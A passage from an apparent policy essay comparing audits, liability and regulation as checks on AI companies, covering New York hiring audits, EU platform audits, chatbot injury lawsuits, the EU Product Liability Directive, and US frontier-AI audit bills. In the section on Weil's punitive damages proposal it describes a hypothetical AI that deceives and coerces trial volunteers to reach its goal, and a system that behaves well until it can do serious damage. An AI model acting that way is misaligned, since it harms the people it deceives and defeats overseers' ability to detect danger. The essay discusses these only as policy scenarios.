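Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues thought the law did not let the department investigate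 proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that it did. If the Comptroller is right, the city could investigate missing audits without a new law.

None of this evidence shows whether hiring has become fairer. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law may do the most good by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. That seems plausible, but human recruiters discriminate too, so applicants may not be better off when an employer drops the software.

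### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to decide that the rules don't apply to them. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an outside audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the platform complies with all of its duties under the Act.

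The auditor must also give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", under the rule reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. Local Law 144 does not require an opinion or any corrective action.

The first reports came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four of them, notes that the accounting firm EY audited Facebook and Instagram, while KPMG audited TikTok. EY also audited Pinterest, which published its report with redactions, according to the references in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). The mandate has quickly created work for large accounting firms, but these firms work for the platforms they audit, just as Gujarat's auditors worked for the companies they audited under the old rules.

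It will be hard to tell whether the audits make users safer. The Act covers every platform above a certain size, so researchers have no unaudited platforms of similar size for comparison. Platforms also changed their practices because of the Act's other duties and the threat of fines. And an auditor who finds that a platform offers a feed without profiling, as the Act requires, has not shown that the feed benefits users.

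Auditors also have to choose what to look at, and *Doing Audits Right?* is about this sampling problem. For example, a platform might handle complaints well in English and badly in Maltese, and an auditor who samples mostly English complaints would miss the difference.

### How a certificate can mislead

Voluntary certificates can also attract untrustworthy companies, because companies choose whether to apply. TRUSTe issued privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

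Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports an earlier version of the research, which covered more than 500,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor, a website safety service, rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for each site's popularity and basic type. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

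The explanation is adverse selection. A dubious company gains much more from a seal than a famous, honest one that customers already trust, and the seal is easy to get if the certifier checks very little. The seal therefore attracts many of the companies it should exclude.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This is compatible with Edelman's results, because certification might have improved each site a little while leaving the certified group worse than the rest. That would count in TRUSTe's favour if the aim was to improve websites, but a visitor who used the seal to choose between sites would still have been misled. TRUSTe could also point out that it certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly, though few visitors would have known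 the difference.

TRUSTe's rival BBBOnline, which had somewhat tougher requirements, did better. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* contrasts the two and finds some value in BBBOnline's seal, though not much. This is modest evidence for certification, and it suggests that adverse selection depends on how hard the certificate is to get.

An auditor can miss a danger altogether, as happened at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado. In July 2011 a private auditor rated its packing facility "superior", with 96 points out of 100, and another audit by the same firm had given it the same rating a year earlier. The farm's cantaloupes then caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, which made 146 people ill in 28 states and killed 30 of them, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*.

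In *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*, the food-safety lawyer Marler writes that the auditor visited only days before the first reported illness and found "total compliance" for many of the machines and procedures that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later criticised.

Congressional investigators found that the audit measured the cantaloupe farm against basic industry standards and ignored the FDA's guidance on fresh produce, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). A representative of an auditing company told them that audits were not meant to help clients improve their food safety standards, according to Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012). Yet retailers often relied on such audits to decide whether food was safe to buy.

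CIDRAP News also reports that the farm had bought a used machine partly on a private auditor's advice. The FDA later named that machine as a probable factor in the outbreak. Auditors who give such advice have a reason not to criticise the result when they later grade it.

One disaster is weak evidence of how often food audits fail. Democrats on the congressional committee pointed to similar episodes in 2009 and 2010, but outbreaks that audits prevent go unreported. The case is better evidence of the limits of what audits cover, since the melons could have been deadly even if the auditor had applied the industry standards perfectly.

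### Which features matter, and do they carry over to AI?

The strongest evidence supports changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. Duflo and colleagues could not test these changes separately, but they give good reasons to think the changes work best together. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing a better audit. Re-checks do less good if plants still reward lenient auditors with more work. Assigning auditors at random won't help if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. The reports became noticeably less favorable to plants when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this payment had an effect of its own.

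Penalties also seem to affect whether audits reduce harm. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator was willing to cut off their power. About a tenth of the plants had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the trial. New York can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day for ignoring Local Law 144, but the law has no penalty for a biased result.

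The other lessons are less certain because they come from comparing cases that differ in many ways. A mandate should make it hard for companies to exempt themselves. The criteria should cover the harm that people care about, which the criteria in the Jensen Farms audit did not. Someone should publish all the results in one place, including the bad ones. New York has no such register, which is one reason Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits.

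The Gujarat reforms would probably be easiest to copy for AI hiring tools. A second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same applicants' records and compare the results, much as the engineering colleges re-measured pollution. The city could assign auditors and charge employers a standard fee. It would still need better data on applicants' race and sex, since ratios calculated correctly from incomplete records can be badly wrong.

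Chatbots are harder to audit than pollution. Two teams could run the same medical questions through a saved version of a model and compare their scores. But they would struggle to reproduce months of conversation like those in Scott Winters's lawsuit, and the company may have changed the product before the second team tests it. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant. There is no comparable limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice, so two honest auditors could agree on the measurements but disagree about whether the product passed.

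Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can replace one another. Forty-two audit firms worked on the Gujarat plants in the first year. Far fewer organisations could examine a frontier AI company, and each would need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments for complex audits, such as financial ones. With so few developers to audit, losing one client could also cost an AI auditor much of its income, which makes the auditee-pays problem more serious.

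Independent funding would not be enough for audits of frontier AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but could still withhold information from it, whereas auditors in Gujarat could count on access to the chimneys they had to test. An auditor of a frontier company would need a legal right to see the relevant systems and records, as well as pay that the company doesn't control.

A law that only required AI companies to hire an auditor every year would recreate the system that failed in Gujarat. Legislators who want better results should fund re-checks of the audits from the start and give a regulator the power to act on what the auditors find.

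## What can lawsuits do that audits cannot, and where do they fail?

Auditors of AI companies usually see only what the company agrees to show them. Anthropic, for example, could decline METR's requests and remove evidence from the published assessment. Someone who sues in an American court can get much more if the claim survives the company's first attempts to have it dismissed. In the stage called discovery, their lawyers can demand internal emails and test results and question executives under oath, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses. If the injured person wins, the court can also order the company to pay damages.

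A court can't act until someone has suffered harm, realised that an AI system was involved and found a lawyer willing to take the case. The injured person then has to prove the case.

### What an injured person has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the person suing must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means that the company owed that person reasonable care. This is usually the easiest part to prove when a product physically injures its user, because makers must generally guard against foreseeable injuries. It is harder when the victim never used the system, for example when a chatbot encouraged a stranger's delusions and the stranger then attacked the victim.

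To prove breach, the injured person must show that a reasonable company would have acted differently. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the probability and size of the harm are both uncertain, and the industry has no settled testing standard that a court could adopt. The best evidence is often in the company's own files, such as a record of managers rejecting a safeguard that staff proposed.

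Causation is probably the hardest part in most chatbot cases. Scott Winters has to show that he would have seen a doctor in time if ChatGPT had answered differently, but many people ignore symptoms even when no chatbot is involved. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit against OpenAI with a similar problem, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication. She cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), which notes that no court has tested whether this contributed to her death. Her parents may have to show both that she would have kept taking the drug without the schedule and that stopping it killed her. The second could be hard to prove because some people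 with epilepsy die even when they take their medication.

AI can also make it harder to prove what caused an injury and who is responsible. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and the company may have changed the model since the injury. A saved conversation proves what the chatbot wrote, but not why. Several companies may have contributed to the injury, such as the model's developer and a business that built a product on it, and each can blame the others.

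The last part is damage of a kind the law recognises, so a near miss gives nobody a claim, however alarming it was. Physical injury counts, but courts are much more reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss or distress alone.

In a product defect claim, the court looks mainly at the product rather than the company's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a cracked bottle, and this category fits AI poorly because every copy of a model is the same. A design defect affects the whole product line. The third kind is a failure to warn, and a company accused of it can point to its disclaimers. Winters would presumably reply that the reminders to see a doctor became rarer when he needed them most.

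In many states, an injured person who claims a design defect must identify a reasonable alternative design. Winters might propose that the chatbot stop discussing a symptom after a user has mentioned it several times and insist on a medical examination. An expert would then need evidence that this works without ruining the product for everyone else, and the company is in a much better position to run that test. California law is more favorable to injured people. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

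### Where the American cases stand

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleges that his death resulted from his long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a platform for talking to artificial characters (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

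In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words, but Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the words were speech.

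This ruling was encouraging for injured people, but it doesn't bind other judges. By January 2026, the parties had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Companies and grieving families both have good reason to settle such cases, but other developers learn little from a settlement about what the law requires. A settlement can also leave the evidence from discovery private.

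Causation is central to *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan it and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that number is right, it is strong evidence that OpenAI had the information it needed to intervene. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that he broke OpenAI's terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

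Many similar suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists five private complaints filed over two days in October 2026, in the same week as the suits by eight state attorneys general. Four came from Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel, who had already filed about a dozen in California's state courts. The courts have combined many of these into one coordinated proceeding, so the families should not have to fight separately over the same internal documents. Other developers face claims too. In November 2026 Google faced allegations that its Gemini chatbot had helped a 13-year-old girl plan how to kill herself, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

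The suits may already have changed how companies behave. OpenAI announced plans for parental controls within days of the Raines' complaint, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. Both companies were also facing bad publicity and attention from regulators, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to these changes.

Some legislators want to make these cases easier to bring. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to help people harmed by AI systems sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would have to deal with evidence and causation to make much difference, as a new European directive does.

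### Europe's new rules on defective products

Since 1985, common European Union rules have made producers strictly liable for defective products. But it has been unclear whether the rules cover software, and injured people have had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link with little help. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces these rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

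The directive defines software as a product. This includes AI systems, whether installed or used over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. While a company still controls the software, it can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a necessary security update (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The rule on updates suits chatbots because companies constantly alter them after launch.

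Under the directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not for purely financial loss. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses them money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

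The rules on evidence are the biggest change for injured people. Once they have presented enough to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that courts can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form. A company may therefore have to compile and explain its test results instead of handing over thousands of raw files. In countries where litigants have traditionally had little access to each other's documents, these rules are a large step towards American-style discovery.

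The injured person still has to prove the case, but the court must presume parts of it in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
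| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Despite disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The second presumption covers only mandatory rules, so failing to meet a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would not trigger it. The last could matter most for AI. According to the directive's preamble, people who bring claims over an AI system do not have to explain its specific characteristics or how these make causation harder to prove.

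A German patient in Winters's position would therefore have a better chance of getting the test records, and might need to show only that a defect was likely if the records were too complicated to interpret. The court would still have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a general-purpose chatbot. The company might cite a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The patient could answer that a chatbot is software, which the new directive expressly covers, and that the fault lies in how it works. That seems the better argument, but no court has settled the question.

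The directive does not apply directly (Covington, 2025), so each country has to write it into national law. Many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that of the 27 member states, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

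These delays matter because an injured person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until it has been transposed into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. The national laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let companies escape liability by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, while Germany generally will. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties".

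In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue for fault under national law. In some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI system's output, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The directive would also have covered harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, and defendants who use an AI system but did not make it.

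The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the revised product rules and the EU's AI Act made the proposal unnecessary, and the Commission was under pressure to simplify its digital laws. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty that favoured large technology companies. A rejected job applicant will have to rely on discrimination, data protection or ordinary fault law, which vary between countries and may help less with proof than the proposal would have.

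### Why economists combine liability with regulation

Easier proof doesn't help if the company has no money or if nobody sues. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

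Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because it leaves them to choose the precautions. This is largely true of AI developers, who have the models, the logs and most of the expertise. But a regulator that sees incident reports from many companies may notice a danger that each of them has missed. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts need to handle only cases where harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise safe companies as well as dangerous ones. Individual lawsuits can still be very expensive, especially if both sides need experts to explain a model.

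Regulation has an advantage over liability when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause. A company can't lose more than its assets, so it has little reason to care whether an accident would cost twice what it owns or a thousand times what it owns. A company's ability to pay can also disappear quickly. Investors valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, according to Harrison Dupré, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million offer from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

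Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Bankruptcy normally puts lawsuits against a company on hold, and people with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders. Garcia had also sued Google, which had far more money, but most injured people won't find a second defendant with that much money.

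Regulation also has the advantage when companies can escape lawsuits. Shavell had in mind harms that are spread thinly over many people, appear years later or are hard to trace. AI can cause all of these. Rejected job applicants can't sue over a hiring tool they don't know about, and a small financial loss isn't worth a lawyer's fee even if a million people suffer it.

Because some of these considerations favour liability and others favour regulation, Shavell supported using both. He explained the logic in a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In the model, some firms are more dangerous than others but the regulator can't tell which, so it sets one standard for all of them. Alone, this standard would be too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Under liability alone, some firms would take too little care because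 they might be unable to pay damages or might avoid a suit. With both, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would if it relied on regulation alone. The standard requires some care even from firms that don't fear lawsuits, and liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to do more than the standard requires.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a similar conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) by studying firms that don't know how much care a court will demand. If the uncertainty is small, a firm may take more care than is worthwhile, because a little extra greatly reduces its chance of losing. If the uncertainty is large, extra care buys less protection and the firm may take too little. A regulatory minimum can correct for too little care, so regulation can complement liability as well as substitute for it. As in Shavell's model, the minimum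 should be lower than it would be if regulation worked alone.

This fits AI quite well, because developers have so few verdicts to guide them. But both arguments are theoretical, and they assume the regulator can set a sensible minimum and enforce it. New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that enforcement can be weak. A minimum standard also doesn't help when a developer is already too cautious and withholds a useful medical product because it can't predict what a jury would decide.

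### A worked example

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. The expected harm would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million. Because the precaution would save society more than it costs, omitting it would be negligent under Hand's formula.

Now suppose that the company is strictly liable and cares only about its own expected costs. Whether it takes the precaution depends on how much money it has and how likely a successful lawsuit is:

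| Company | Expected payments without the precaution | Expected payments with it | Saving | Does it spend the $2m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and always loses in court | $10m | $5m | $5m | Yes |
| Has $100m in assets and always loses in court | $1m | $0.5m | $0.5m | No |
| Can pay in full but loses in court 30% of the time | $3m | $1.5m | $1.5m | No |
| Has $100m in assets and loses in court 30% of the time | $0.3m | $0.15m | $0.15m | No |

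For the precaution to pay for itself, a company that always loses in court would need at least $400 million in assets, and a company that can pay in full would need at least a 40% chance of losing. Better evidence rules, like those in the European directive, could raise a company's chance of losing from 30% to above 40%, but the precaution still wouldn't pay for itself at the company with $100 million.

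The results change under negligence, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. The solvent company that loses 30% of the time would save its whole $3 million in expected payments, so it would buy the precaution. The company with $100 million would save only $1 million and still refuse. The result for the solvent company assumes the court would accept this precaution as sufficient, but Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's argument is about companies that can't be sure of that.

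Courts could also make the solvent company face roughly the full cost of the harm by multiplying every award by 3.3, to make up for the 70% of cases that fail. But a company that has only $100 million can't pay more than that, whatever the multiplier. A regulator could require the precaution before that company operates, if the regulator knows the precaution exists and can check that the company uses it.

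### Punitive damages for harms that nobody could pay for

The largest AI companies have far more than $100 million, but some of the harms feared from advanced AI would exceed any company's assets. If an AI system caused a global catastrophe, there might be no court left to hear the claim. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil calls these risks uninsurable. Ordinary damages give companies almost no reason to reduce them.

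Weil proposes that courts charge companies for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In his example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some suffer harm. The victims' losses might be modest, but the accident shows that the company released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal. In a more capable system, the same fault could be catastrophic. The court would therefore add punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk the company took. Weil would also treat the development of the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He would require these developers to carry insurance.

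Punitive awards calculated this way can be very large. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $100 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident that reveals the same fault. For the company to expect to pay $100 million, the punitive award after the smaller accident would have to be $10 billion. A $20 million precaution that halved both risks would save the company only about $50,000 in expected ordinary damages, so without the punitive award the company would have no financial reason to take it. With the award, the precaution would reduce expected damages by about $50 million.

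This is an ingenious answer to a real gap in the law, and unlike regulation, it doesn't require anyone to work out the right precaution in advance. One serious objection is that the award in this example is 1,000 times the victims' losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the actual damages would be constitutional. Weil's defenders can point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's conduct could have done much more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and a catastrophe would mostly injure such people. State law is another obstacle. California, for example, generally allows punitive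 damages only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, but Weil wants them to be available even when a company has done nothing so blameworthy.

Solvency is a problem here too. A company with $100 million can't pay a $10 billion award, so the award would deter it no more than ordinary damages of $100 million. Weil's proposal therefore needs compulsory insurance, and it works only to the extent that insurers are willing to cover such risks.

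Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true probability in the example were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion, so a tenfold error in the estimate produces a tenfold error in the damages. Expert witnesses would probably disagree by more than that. A court has to decide with whatever evidence it has, and charging a company nothing would treat the risk as zero, which is almost certainly too low. But a developer that can't predict within billions of dollars what it might owe may abandon useful products along with dangerous ones.

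The most important question about Weil's proposal is whether small accidents have the same causes as large ones and happen first. If so, a company that prevents the small ones also makes a catastrophe less likely. Otherwise, it could reduce its expected damages by suppressing the visible failures while leaving the larger danger untouched. A company might also conceal accidents, since each one it admits could cost it billions. And a system capable of causing a catastrophe might cause no small accidents beforehand, perhaps because it behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage. In that case no one could sue until after the catastrophe, and only someone with the power to inspect or stop the system beforehand could help.

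## How do regulators use private audits?

Regulators can act before a catastrophe, but they rarely have enough staff to examine every company themselves. Many therefore require companies to hire private auditors, whose findings the regulators then rely on. How well this works depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor, what standard the auditor applies, who sees the report, and what happens after a bad finding.

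A voluntary accord between the White House and six American companies leaves most of these matters to the companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it in September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist.

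### Illinois and the company's own framework

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The Act applies to large frontier developers, meaning big companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. From January 1, 2028, each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with this part of the law.

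According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor's report must state whether the developer complied, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough authority. The developer sends a redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and publishes a redacted copy and a summary.

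The auditor can't fine anyone or delay a model. But the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the auditor finds that a developer didn't, that finding is evidence of a breach. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. These are very small amounts for a company with billions in revenue, which may worry more about bad publicity.

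The main weakness is that the company writes the framework it is audited against. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that fails a particular test for help with biological weapons, while another promises to "consider" such failures. The first promise is specific enough that an auditor could easily catch the developer breaking it, but the second is so vague that the developer can hardly break it. An annual audit could therefore encourage companies to promise less.

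The review of internal controls may be the more valuable part, because it could reveal that managers are ignoring the safety team. DLA Piper notes that the Act doesn't define "internal controls", so the first auditors will have considerable freedom in how deeply they look.

### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

A federal bill would add an auditor who judges whether the framework itself is good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with two more sponsors from each party. Congress has not passed it. The bill has three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones:

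| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; commission an annual compliance audit |
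| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The annual audit resembles the Illinois one. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder for developers to rely on vague promises.

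The verifier is an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. To get a federal licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. California's SB 813 had already proposed a form of private certification, but linked it to protection from lawsuits.

The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad one. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this judgement. If the IVO later decides that new information has invalidated a favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. This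 partly solves the problem of findings about AI systems quickly going out of date.

If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violate an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

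The bill is less clear about what happens when an IVO finds a serious problem that is not imminent. It would fine developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file reports, but it sets no specific fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. It would require the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the effect of the assessments would depend largely on those rules.

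The standard is also odd because it treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could be very dangerous and still pass. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. It passes even if the company refuses to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would halve the risk, although omitting that precaution would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. An IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which auditors don't normally know how to do.

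Developers would choose among licensed IVOs. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that supports the bill, said in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that he hopes for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". But competition improves audits only if auditors earn more by being accurate than by being lenient. Auditors in Gujarat also competed, and the factories hired the lenient ones.

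Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This is a good incentive in principle, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO might keep its licence for years. The Under Secretary could also order re-checks of an IVO's findings, like those in the Gujarat trial, but the bill doesn't require them.

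### What would happen to the state laws

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what the bill was meant to preempt, or displace. The Illinois audits might therefore never have started.

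Preemption had already drawn criticism to an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. It would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July bill narrowed preemption to the subjects it regulated itself, but dropped the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

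Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer preempts stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If it passed in that form, a very large developer might have to satisfy an auditor in Illinois as well as a federal IVO. Much of the work would overlap, but Illinois could keep enforcing its law if a federal administration lost interest. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan is still talking to him.

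### Europe's conformity assessments

Private auditors have a limited role under the EU's AI Act. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a company must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets legal requirements. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. For nearly all of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration, and puts the CE mark on the product.

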